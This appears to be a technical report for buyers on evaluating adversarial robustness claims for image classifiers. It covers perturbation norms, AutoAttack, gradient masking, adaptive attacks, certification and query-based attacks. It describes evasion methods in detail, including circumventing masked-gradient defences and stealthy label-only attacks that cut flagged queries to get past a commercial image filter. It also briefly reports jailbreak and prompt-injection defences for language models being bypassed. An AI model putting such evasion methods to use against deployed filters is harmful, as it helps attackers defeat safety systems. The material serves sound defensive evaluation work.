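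They also propose an index for ranking models without choosing an ε. For each image, they find the smallest successful change against each model and take the largest of these values. Together, these values describe an imaginary model that is as robust on each image as the best real model. The index is the area under a model's curve divided by the area under the imaginary model's curve, so a model that matched the imaginary one everywhere would score 100%.

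Scores on this index differ greatly between norms. The table shows three CIFAR-10 models, each trained against a different norm, and their ranks among the 20.

| Norm used in training | L0 index | L1 index | L2 index | L-infinity index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 36.0% (13th) | 25.5% (14th) | 54.2% (16th) | 87.7% (1st) |
| L2 | 50.1% (5th) | 64.1% (2nd) | 82.0% (1st) | 54.5% (12th) |
| L1 | 63.4% (3rd) | 81.9% (1st) | 73.9% (3rd) | 43.3% (16th) |

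The model that ranked first against L-infinity perturbations ranked in the bottom half for the other three norms. At an L1 budget of 12, it classified 7.8% of images correctly, while the model trained against L1 classified 51.7% correctly. A model trained against L1, L2 and L-infinity together ranked second in L0 and third in L1 but 15th in L-infinity, so training against several norms doesn't guarantee a high rank in each.

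The index avoids choosing an ε by giving equal weight to every budget up to the one at which the imaginary model fails on its last image, including budgets so large that they may change what the picture shows. A model's score also depends on which other models are in the pool, and adding a strong one can lower it. A buyer is better off with the curve than with the index, and Scionis and colleagues themselves advise choosing between models partly by where on the curve robustness matters for the intended use.

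Rankings under AutoAttack also changed a lot when they varied the budget. In L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places somewhere in the tested range. In L-infinity, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places. Yet they show only two pairs of models that swap order at budgets above the leaderboard's, and say one is the only such case they observed in L-infinity.

Part of the explanation is that the rank counts cover the whole range of budgets, including those below the leaderboard's. At very small budgets, a model's rank depends mostly on its accuracy without an attack. A small difference in accuracy can also move a model a few places. At the L2 budget of 0.5, five of the CIFAR-10 models score between 64.2% and 65.8% under AutoAttack, a spread of 16 images out of 1,000. The ImageNet model that ranks first at 4/255 leads by a single image and ranks fourth on the index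 for the whole curve.

Even so, the single L-infinity case looks like an undercount. The model that ranks first in L-infinity on the index scores 66.5% at 8/255, while two others both score 67.8%. The RobustBench entries that appear to match these models also show it behind both without an attack, at 88.74% against 92.16% and 92.44%. A model that scores lower both without an attack and at 8/255 can hardly have the largest total area unless it overtakes the others at larger budgets.

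The curves also make it possible to reject a weak model early, because more attack effort can only lower a model's curve. If a new model's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an existing model's curve after 12,000, Scionis and colleagues reject the new model without running the other 8,000 queries. They demonstrate this on a pair of CIFAR-10 models under L-infinity perturbations. The method assumes that a stronger attack would not also lower the existing model's curve.

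### Converting between norms

A perturbation budget in one norm allows a range of sizes in another, so no fixed rate converts between them. For an image with n values, an L-infinity budget of ε allows a change with an L2 size of at most ε√n and an L1 size of at most εn. The change reaches both limits when the attacker changes every value by ε.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing every value by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 size of 1.74 (8/255 × √3,072), more than three times the usual L2 budget of 0.5. A 224 by 224 colour image, a common size for ImageNet, has 150,528 values, so changing each by 4/255 gives an L2 size of about 6.1, twice the usual budget of 3.0.

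| | CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | ImageNet, 224 × 224 |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity budget | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Largest L2 size it allows | 1.74 | 6.1 |
| Customary L2 budget | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Largest L1 size it allows | 96 | 2,361 |
| L1 budget in the tests by Scionis and colleagues | 12 | 40 |

An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.5 can use all of it to change one value by half the brightness range, about 127 levels. That is 16 times the 8 levels that an L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows. If the attacker spreads the same L2 budget evenly over the image, each value can shift by only about 2.3 levels. Each budget therefore allows changes that the other doesn't, and passing a test in one norm doesn't imply passing in the other. The ImageNet L2 budget of 3.0 would let an attacker turn three black pixels white, which an L-infinity budget of 4/255 doesn't allow.

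A linear classifier shows why two models can swap places when the norm changes. Its answer changes when the weighted total of the input values crosses zero. The smallest L-infinity change that does this is the total divided by the sum of the absolute weights. The smallest L2 change is the total divided by the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Suppose two classifiers both give a four-value image a total of 1. Classifier A has weights 2, 0, 0 and 0, and classifier B has four weights of 0.8. Under L-infinity, the smallest change is 0.5 for A and 0.3125 for B, so A is harder to attack. Under L2, it is 0.5 for A and 0.625 for B, so B is harder to attack.

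| | Smallest L-infinity change | Smallest L2 change |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 1 / 2 = 0.5 | 1 / 2 = 0.5 |
| Classifier B | 1 / 3.2 = 0.31 | 1 / 1.6 = 0.63 |

One model can be more robust than another in L-infinity and less robust in L2. Risse and colleagues prove that changing the norm only stretches or squeezes a linear classifier's robustness curve. The amount depends on the weights, so two curves that cross in one norm may not cross in another. They also found a reversal in trained networks, where a model trained against L2 perturbations was more robust than MMR-UNIV at an L-infinity budget of 2/255 but less robust at an L2 budget of 0.1.

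### How image size changes the meaning of epsilon

Enlarging a perturbed 32 by 32 image to 128 by 128 by repeating each pixel 16 times leaves the picture and the pattern on it looking the same. The L-infinity size of the perturbation does not change, but its L2 size becomes four times as large, and its L1 and L0 sizes become 16 times as large. An L2 budget of 0.5 would have to become 2.0 to allow the same pattern.

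A fixed L2 budget becomes stricter on the attacker as the target fills more pixels, so its effect depends on the sensor and the range. A truck that fills 32 by 32 pixels at long range fills about 128 by 128 at a quarter of the distance. The customary L2 budgets grow roughly with the square root of the number of values in the image. An ImageNet image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, which would turn the CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 into 3.5, and the customary ImageNet budget is 3.0.

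An L-infinity budget needs no correction for image size when the perturbation pattern stays the same, but a larger image still gives the attacker more values to change. In the linear explanation of adversarial examples, changing more values shifts the weighted sum further, unless the weights are smaller to match.

The size of a perturbation also depends on where in the system the tester measures it. Suppose the software shrinks the camera's image before classifying it, by averaging each four-by-four block of pixels into one. If an attacker changes one camera pixel by half its range, the averaged pixel changes by a sixteenth of that, or 0.031, which is almost exactly 8/255. The same attack then has an L-infinity size of 0.5 in the camera's image and 8/255 in the classifier's input. If a report gives ε without the image size and processing stage, readers can't tell which of these sizes it means.

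A suitable budget depends on what the images show as well as on their size. Risse and colleagues measured the smallest L-infinity distance between two images with different correct labels, using up to 10,000 images from most of their datasets. It was 0.88 for handwritten digits, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for German traffic signs, though the traffic-sign images are the same size as those in CIFAR-10. A distance of 0.07 is about 18 brightness levels. The image halfway between those two signs is about nine levels from each, so no classifier could label both signs correctly under every perturbation of up to nine levels, and the customary budget of 8/255 is just below that. Most signs are further apart than this pair, but a buyer whose system must separate similar vehicles could have a tester make the same measurement on its own images before fixing a budget.

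### Current scores at the standard budgets

A buyer can use the RobustBench leaderboards to check whether a bidder's score is plausible. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 figures at 8/255 come directly from those leaderboards. The other two come from the project's tables, as reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software.

| Images | Budget | Leader without an attack | Leader's robust accuracy | Date |
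|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 2 April 2026 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% | 28 February 2026 |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 3 April 2026 |
| ImageNet | L-infinity 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% | 28 February 2026 |

The leading CIFAR-10 model, by Bartoldson and colleagues, was trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images. Bunzel gives a higher figure of 75.28% for MeanSparse, but that model's robust accuracy fell to 73.10% under an attack adapted to it, and RobustBench ranks it second. A classifier with no special training scores 94.78% without an attack and 0% at 8/255.

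CIFAR-100 has images of the same size as CIFAR-10 but 100 labels instead of ten. At the same perturbation budget, attacks succeed on about 21% of the images that the leading CIFAR-10 model classified correctly before the attack, and about 43% for the leading CIFAR-100 model. The two models were trained on different data, so the number of labels may not explain the whole gap. Still, a bidder whose system distinguishes 60 types of vehicle shouldn't have to match the CIFAR-10 figure.

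These leaders may not be the strongest models that exist. RobustBench's code had last changed on 31 March 2025 when Ecosyste.ms checked it that August. RobustBench also covers only L-infinity and L2 attacks and common corruptions such as noise, because its maintainers consider these the most studied settings. It has no L1 or L0 leaderboard, so a buyer could not use it to look up the weaknesses that Scionis and colleagues found.

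### The case for a single budget

Researchers usually defend the single budget because it lets them compare results across papers, and this is a good argument. RobustBench's maintainers started the project when there were already more than 3,000 papers in the field and it was unclear which methods worked. At a fixed 8/255, the leaderboard shows the model by Mądry and colleagues at 44.04% robust accuracy and the present leader at 73.71%. If each research group had chosen its own ε, it could have picked the one at which its model did best, and nobody could have measured that progress.

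Comparing papers requires a common budget, and a tester who measures the whole L-infinity curve can still report the result at 8/255. In the tests by Scionis and colleagues, that result was on average within a few tenths of a percentage point of AutoAttack's. Liang and colleagues call robust accuracy at a preset ε "often a bad metric", because the smallest successful change for each image gives more information.

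The better argument for reporting attack success at a single budget is that it settles the ranking. When two models' curves of success rate against budget cross, neither model is better overall until somebody decides which budgets matter. Researchers comparing training methods may reasonably agree on 8/255. A buyer has to choose too, and one who copies 8/255 from a leaderboard into a contract has chosen without considering the enemy.

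The extra computation needed for a full curve is a weaker objection. In L-infinity, AutoAttack used up to 6,691 queries per image on the 13 check models, compared with 12,000 for the most thorough minimum-norm test. On the models that take longest to test, a full curve therefore needs roughly twice as many queries as one AutoAttack score. Scionis and colleagues ran their experiments on a single graphics processor.

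## Checking that the attack was strong enough

Two testers can attack the same model at the same budget and report very different robust accuracies if one uses a stronger attack. In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran several attack programs against one defended CIFAR-10 classifier, all at an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| C&W, an attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2017 | 71.72% |
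| Projected gradient descent | 60.64% |
| AutoAttack | 56.80% |
| DAWA, 100 steps | 35.60% |
| DAWA, longer version with 1,000 steps | 26.42% |

Counting all test images, the developer of this classifier could have reported an attack success rate of 28% or of 74%.

An attack that fools a model on an image shows that the model is vulnerable there, but a failed attack doesn't show that the model is robust, because the attack may have missed a change within the budget that would work. The measured attack success rate is therefore a lower bound on what the best possible attacker could achieve, which might be much higher, so a low rate can mean either a strong model or a weak attack.

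### Gradient masking

Most white-box attacks follow the gradient, which shows which way to change each input value to increase the model's error. Gradient masking occurs when a model has no useful gradient to follow, although changes that fool it may still exist. For example, if the software rounds every brightness value to one of eight levels before classifying the image, a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. A slightly larger change can still cross a rounding threshold and alter the model's answer.

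In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose developers claimed robustness to white-box attackers. Seven relied on masked gradients. Some included a step with no usable gradient, some added randomness, and some ran so many computations in sequence that the gradient shrank to almost zero or grew too large to use.

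They found a way around each problem. If a step has no gradient, the attacker runs the image through the real defence but uses a smooth approximation of that step when calculating the gradient. If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. If it involves long computations, the attacker rewrites the problem so that the search avoids them. Under the developers' own threat models, four of the seven defences fell to 0% accuracy, one to 5% and one to 9%. The seventh, which protected a classifier of handwritten digits, kept 55%. These figures exclude the adversarial training that some developers had combined with their defences.

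One of the seven defenses, thermometer encoding, replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its developers measured 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, and 80% when they added adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues cut these figures to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training alone gave 47%, so adding the encoding had made the model less robust, apparently because the developers had trained it against a weak attack. Their own results contained a clue that their white-box attack was weak, because it cut accuracy only to 80% while a transfer attack, which uses far less information about the model, cut it to 67%.

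Masking can also happen by accident in fielded systems. Many surveillance feeds compress their video, and JPEG compression was among the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke. A tester who runs an ordinary white-box attack through the compression step may get a low success rate because of masking alone.

The two defences that did not mask gradients both used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not disprove their developers' claims.

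### What AutoAttack runs

Before 2020, testers usually ran projected gradient descent with settings they had picked themselves, and a poor choice could make a weak model look strong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack so that testers would have nothing to tune. It combines four attacks:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy is projected gradient descent that sets its own step size. It starts with large steps, and when progress stalls it halves them and restarts from the best image so far. Cross-entropy is the usual measure of a classifier's error.
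- Auto-PGD with the difference of logits ratio runs the same search with another measure of error, aiming at nine wrong labels in turn.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, again trying nine labels.
- Square Attack ignores gradients. It makes up to 5,000 queries, trying random changes and keeping those that help.

The second measure of error, the difference of logits ratio, avoids a flaw in cross-entropy. When a classifier is extremely confident, its cross-entropy gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying all the classifier's scores by 1,000 can cause this without changing any of its answers. The difference of logits ratio divides one gap between scores by another, so the multiplier cancels out.

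Croce and Hein's results for four CIFAR-10 models show why one attack isn't enough. The figures are robust accuracies at a perturbation budget of 8/255 or 0.031, and the first row is the RobustBench model with 59.53%.

| Model | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, logits ratio | FAB | Square | All four | Developers' figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustBench example | 89.69% | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% | 62.5% |
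| Model B | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Model C | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| Model D | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

The four attacks roughly agree on the RobustBench model. Model B looks almost invulnerable to cross-entropy attacks, but two of the other attacks succeed on every image. Against Model D, FAB found no adversarial examples, and the black-box Square Attack succeeded more often than all three white-box attacks.

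Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models this way. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than in the developers' own tests for all but one model, where it was 0.03 points higher. It was more than 10 points lower for 13 models, and more than 30 points lower for eight of those. On average, AutoAttack used about as much computation as the developers' tests.

These results, and the fact that it has no settings to tune, help explain why AutoAttack became the default. RobustBench, whose leaderboard had more than 120 models by 2022, also adopted it. Researchers in neighbouring fields now use it too. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), which is mainly about privacy, attributes its popularity to fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and a diverse set of attacks. Croce and Hein made a more modest claim, proposing AutoAttack as the "minimal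 test" for any new defence.

### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how the defence works. AutoAttack isn't adaptive, because it runs the same four attacks against every model. The larger 2026 ensembles of Scionis and colleagues choose among their attacks automatically, but they aren't designed for a particular defence either.

AutoAttack can overstate robustness, as it did for the dummy-class defence that Yu and colleagues attacked. This defence gives a ten-label classifier ten more labels, one shadowing each real label, and trains it to put attacked images in the shadow labels. If "shadow cat" has the highest score, the system answers "cat". AutoAttack tries to raise any other label's score above that of "cat", and the easiest one to raise is usually "shadow cat", which leaves the system's answer unchanged. DAWA lowers the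 scores of "cat" and "shadow cat" together. On a leading model of this type, robust accuracy was 58.61% under AutoAttack and 29.52% under DAWA.

Developers often run adaptive attacks on their own defences, but these can be too weak. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested 13 defences from leading conferences. The developers of nearly all of them had tried adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues still got past all 13 without new techniques, in most cases cutting accuracy to that of an undefended or baseline model. A common mistake among the developers was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without working out what to change for the new one. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated, which is a problem for a buyer who wants to specify a tool and a passing score.

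Twelve of the 13 defences protected image classifiers and one protected an audio system, and there is less evidence on detectors. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that adaptive attacks easily bypassed the patch defence SAC, while another, PAD, held up. It attributes PAD's resistance partly to the difficulty of optimising gradients through a large segmentation model, and a third defence's resistance partly to randomness. The 2018 defences looked strong under the same conditions, so PAD's result should probably be treated as provisional. The same caution applies to black-box tests, because adaptive attacks there "remain largely underexplored", according to *Dashed Line Defense* (2026).

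The same pattern has appeared with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Some defences lose little accuracy under stronger attacks. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04% under AutoAttack.

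### The same attack in different software

Even if a test report names a strong attack, the testers may have used a weak implementation of it, because most attacks have several. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, allowing each implementation at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. It scored each one by its optimality, which is 100% if its robustness curve is as low as the curve from all the attacks combined.

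With L1 changes on CIFAR-10, the original version of Auto-PGD scored 90.9%, and the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox scored 26%. The toolbox version scored lower because it was set to restart the search five times at each budget instead of once, so it used up its 2,000 passes before trying the smaller budgets. IBM built HEART, the Pentagon's test toolkit, from this toolbox.

This gap partly reflects the cap on passes. A tester who runs the toolbox at one fixed budget, with no cap, might lose nothing from the extra restarts. The gap was also smaller in L-infinity, 97.5% against 77.5%. Cinà and colleagues did not test HEART. A tester can change the setting, but should report the one used.

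An attack's original code isn't always the better choice. On ImageNet, the original Auto-PGD scored 39.1% in L-infinity, while a version from another library, AdvLib, scored 97%. The original used the cross-entropy loss, and AdvLib used the difference of logits ratio loss.

Computing effort is just as hard to compare. One step may take two passes through the model or many more, depending on restarts and internal searches, so two attacks that both ran for 1,000 steps may have done very different amounts of computation. Cinà and colleagues warn in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that a model certified with a poor attack may still be easy to fool, and they advise testers to audit the attack's implementation before relying on it. For a buyer, this means asking for the library and its version, the measure of error, the number of steps and restarts, and the total passes per image.

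### Proving that no attack can work

In certification, the tester proves that no change up to a certain size, called the image's certified radius, can alter the model's answer for that image. Finding the largest radius for which this holds quickly becomes impractical as networks grow, so certification methods compute one that may be smaller.

The most widely applicable method is randomized smoothing, in the form that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave it. It works with any classifier:

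1. Choose a noise level σ (sigma), and add random normal noise with that standard deviation to every value in the image.
2. Classify the noisy copy, and repeat with fresh noise, often 100,000 times.
3. Return the label with the most votes. This voting system is called the smoothed classifier, and the certificate covers it and not the original model.
4. From the votes, calculate a value p such that the winning label's true probability is almost certainly at least p.
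5. If p is above one half, the certified radius in L2 is:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so a share p of a normal distribution lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the mean. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28, so with σ = 0.25 the radius is 0.25 × 1.28, or about 0.32.

The formula comes from the most damage a change can do. An attacker's change of L2 size d shifts the cloud of noisy copies by d/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, this lowers the winning label's probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With d = 0.2, the probability would drop from 0.9 to about 0.68, and the label would still win. At d = 0.32, it would reach one half, and the vote could flip. Cohen and colleagues prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

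On CIFAR-10, an L2 radius also covers every L-infinity change up to about 1/55 of its size.

| p | Certified L2 radius at σ = 0.25 | Largest shift of every value that it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.3 brightness levels |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 1.5 levels |
| 0.99 | 0.58 | 2.7 levels |
| 0.999 | 0.77 | 3.6 levels |

Even if all 100,000 noisy copies got the same label, the certified radius at σ = 0.25 would be only about 0.95, at 99.9% confidence. Larger radii need more noise, which makes the images harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, with a model that was 67% accurate without an attack. At a radius of 3.0, the customary ImageNet budget, they certified 12%, and accuracy without an attack fell to 44%.

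Sampling is also slow. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images by sampling takes over 1,500 hours on one graphics processor, or about 110 seconds per image. They train a second network to predict the votes in a single pass, and its certified accuracy stays within 0.84 points of the sampling method's.

Another approach is to use a Lipschitz network, which is built with a known cap, L, on how much its scores can change per unit change in the input. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the L2 radius as the winning label's lead over the runner-up divided by (√2 × L). If L is 1 and the lead is 0.5, the radius is about 0.35. The calculation takes one pass through the network and no sampling, but the developer has to design the network for it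 from the start.

### Current certified accuracies

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the budget. Both conditions matter because a certificate proves only that the answer is stable. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out that a certificate can guarantee that a model that is confidently wrong about an image stays wrong.

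Certifying robustness at large radii remains difficult. At an L2 radius of 2.0, *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports certified accuracy of 24.8% on ImageNet, compared with 19% for Cohen and colleagues in 2019, and 12.5% on CIFAR-10. An L2 radius of 1.74 is enough to cover every L-infinity change of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, so the 12.5% also holds for that budget. The best model on the RobustBench leaderboard scores 73.71% at the same budget, but nobody has proved that a better attack won't lower that score.

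Certified accuracy is much higher at small radii. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026), which tests an alternative type of neural network, reports certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 of 59.01% to 79.78% at a radius of 8/255. This is an L2 radius, about a sixteenth of the customary L2 budget of 0.5, so the results don't show that certified models have overtaken the leaderboard. If an attacker spread the perturbation evenly over the image, each value would change by about a seventh of a brightness level, which is less than the smallest change an 8-bit image can store.

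*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) also finds that certified radii from smoothing are typically smaller than changes that people can't see.

### Bracketing the true figure

Attacks and certificates err in opposite directions, so together they give a range:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

When attack success is measured over all test images, the true success rate is at least the rate the attack achieved and at most 100% minus the certified accuracy.

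The range between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can be very narrow. Croce and Hein's tests include a classifier of handwritten digits with a proved robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at an L-infinity budget of 0.3. Its developers' own attack left it with 96.38% accuracy, and AutoAttack lowered that to 93.96%. The true figure is therefore between 93.32% and 93.96%, so no future attack within that budget can lower the measured accuracy by more than 0.64 points. Few buyers can expect so narrow a range for a system that handles photographs. If a certificate guarantees 15% and the best attack leaves 60%, the buyer knows only that the true robust accuracy is between those figures, and how hard the testers tried matters a great deal.

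Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can be compared only if they come from the same model, images, norm and budget. For example, the result of an attack on the original classifier can't be compared with a certificate for its smoothed version. If a bidder's certified accuracy is higher than its accuracy under attack on the same test, one of the two figures is wrong.

The range also applies only to changes within the norm and budget. Turning a single black pixel white is a change of 1.73 in L2 norm, so a certified L2 radius of 0.32 doesn't cover it, even if it makes little difference to a person looking at the picture.

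### Warning signs in a test report

Athalye and colleagues list behaviours that suggest an attack was too weak to test a model properly. Even without access to the model, a buyer can ask for test results that would show most of these behaviours.

- The success rate doesn't reach 100% as the budget grows without limit. An attacker with no limit can replace the whole picture, so every model should fail. In the AttackBench tests, one attack in the Foolbox library succeeded on only 42.9% of CIFAR-10 images with no limit in L-infinity.
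- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so this should not happen. Model D above is an example.
- More steps bring no gain from the start. A 100-step attack should do clearly better than a one-step attack, and if it doesn't, the search is probably stuck. The rate should then level off, and if it is still rising at the last step count, the tester stopped too early. Levelling off isn't proof of strength, though, since Croce and Hein found that projected gradient descent with a fixed step size often levels off at a poor result.
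- Random changes within the budget fool the model on images where the attack failed. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more per image.
- Nobody ran an adaptive attack. It helps to ask what the testers changed in their attack because of this particular system. If they only ran AutoAttack, they changed nothing. If the developer's own staff designed the attack, the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke are a reason to have somebody else try.

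Athalye and colleagues don't claim that their list catches every case of masking, so a model can pass all these checks and still be weak.

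## Matching access and queries to what an attacker could obtain

A strong white-box test measures how well a system holds up against an enemy who has its weights. An enemy who has only seen the system from a distance may succeed far less often with the same ε, so a buyer needs to know what access the tester gave the attacker and whether a real enemy could get it.

Five levels of access cover most tests, from the most access to the least.

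1. Full weights. The attacker runs the model on its own computers, calculates gradients and uses projected gradient descent or AutoAttack. It needs the model's files and ordinary computing equipment.
2. Architecture and training data, without the weights. The attacker trains its own copy, attacks the copy with gradients, and uses the altered images on the real model.
3. Scores from queries. The attacker sends images to the model, sees the score for each label, and looks for changes that lower the score of the correct one.
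4. Labels from queries. The attacker sees only the final answer, so it has to search for the point at which the answer flips.
5. A substitute model only. The attacker can't query the target and doesn't know how the developer built it. It collects its own images, guesses an architecture, trains a substitute and hopes that attacks on the substitute also fool the target.

### Attacking through queries

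An attacker who sees scores could estimate the gradient by slightly changing each input value in turn and recording how the scores change. A single attack step would take about 3,000 queries on a CIFAR-10 image and 150,000 on a 224 by 224 colour image, so practical attacks, such as AutoAttack's Square Attack, change many values at once. With a limit of 5,000 queries per image, Square Attack brought the RobustBench example model's accuracy to within about seven percentage points of the full AutoAttack result, so withholding the weights gave that model little protection.

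Labels reveal less, because most small changes leave the answer the same. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, describe the procedure that most label-only attacks share:

1. Choose a direction of change and go far enough along it to reach an image that the model gets wrong.
2. Search between that image and the original for the boundary where the answer flips. Halving the gap each time, ten queries locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the distance.
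3. Adjust the direction, keep the adjustment if it brings the boundary closer to the original image, and repeat.

The attacks differ mainly in how they adjust the direction. HopSkipJump tries many small random changes near the boundary and uses the model's outputs to estimate how to change the direction. RayS, designed for L-infinity budgets, shifts every value up or down by the same amount and tries reversing the shift in one rectangle of the image at a time.

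The first label-only method, the Boundary Attack, needed over 100,000 queries to find small perturbations reliably. Later attacks cut this by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Debenedetti and colleagues ran several of them against an ImageNet classifier and recorded how many queries each needed before its median perturbation shrank to a set size. They also counted flagged queries, where the model gave the answer the attacker wanted to avoid.

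| Attack | Target size of the median change | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | L-infinity, 8/255 | 328 | 244 (74%) |
| HopSkipJump | L-infinity, 8/255 | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| HopSkipJump | L2, 10 | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| Sign-OPT | L2, 10 | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| Boundary Attack | L2, 10 | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| OPT | L2, 10 | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |

When the median change is 8/255, the attack has succeeded on about half the images at that budget, so RayS reaches an attack success rate of roughly 50% after 328 queries. HopSkipJump needs about 11 times as many. If a tester capped both attacks at 328 queries, the same model would look much safer against HopSkipJump. The L2 query counts are for an easy target, because a distance of 10 is more than three times the customary ImageNet budget of 3.0.

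More queries can't undo a success the attacker has already found, so the attack success rate can only stay level or rise as the query limit grows. A tester can plot the rate against the limit, as a robustness curve plots accuracy against ε. A rate at one limit, like a rate at one ε, doesn't show how the result changes at other values, so a buyer should ask for rates at several limits.

### Queries that raise the alarm

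Counting queries treats them all as equally costly, which Debenedetti and colleagues think is wrong for security systems. If someone uploads a harmless picture to a site that filters indecent images, nothing happens. If the filter flags the picture, the site may suspend the account. They write the attacker's cost as:

cost = (total queries × base cost) + (flagged queries × extra cost of being flagged)

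Researchers found that at least half of the queries in every attack they tested were flagged. They then redesigned the attacks to use fewer flagged queries and more harmless ones. Suppose the filter's boundary lies at one of 1,000 positions between the original image and one that gets past the filter. Repeatedly halving the range finds the boundary in about ten queries, of which about five are flagged. An attacker who starts at the image that gets past the filter and moves toward the original one position at a time might need hundreds of queries, but only the last is flagged.

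The redesigned RayS made 2.1 to 2.5 times fewer flagged queries than the original and got past a commercial image filter. At those ratios, the run in the table would still include about 100 flagged queries. The trade-off was much worse in L2, where the stealthiest attack made only 1.5 to 1.8 times fewer flagged queries but 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged ones. Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that this trade-off is worthwhile only if one flagged query is as bad for the attacker as roughly 1,000 unflagged ones.

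*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) objects that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects instead that the stealthy attacks can need millions of harmless queries for every hundred flagged ones, and that the harmless queries also use resources. A report on a query-based attack should therefore give the number of both flagged and harmless queries, as Debenedetti and colleagues recommend.

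A flagged query could harm an attacker far more on a battlefield. If an enemy wants to hide a tank from a drone, each flagged query means the drone has recognised the tank, and few armies would accept a hundred such detections to perfect a paint scheme.

### RAND's experiment on the attacker's knowledge

An attacker who can't query the target has to rely on a transfer attack, whose success depends on how closely the substitute model resembles the target. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2022 by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, gives an early measurement of this. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 to 73% accuracy and attacked it five times, giving the attacker different knowledge each time. They used the fast gradient sign method, which calculates the gradient once and moves every input value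 by ε in the direction that increases the network's error. In every case except the white-box one, the attacker trained a substitute, and the researchers made the attacker guess wrong about any information it lacked.

| What the attacker had | Fall in accuracy | Accuracy left | ASR on images first classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 65 points | 8% | 89% |
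| Training data and architecture | 63 points | 10% | 86% |
| Training data only | 57 points | 16% | 78% |
| Architecture only | 58 points | 15% | 79% |
| Neither | 55 points | 18% | 75% |

The last column is the fall in accuracy divided by 73%. An attacker who knew nothing about the model still reduced accuracy 85% as much as one who had its weights, and Zhang and colleagues judged either attack enough to disrupt the system's user. They also repeated the no-knowledge attack after heavily blurring the attacker's training images, to imitate an enemy with a different sensor. The network's accuracy was then 20% instead of 18%.

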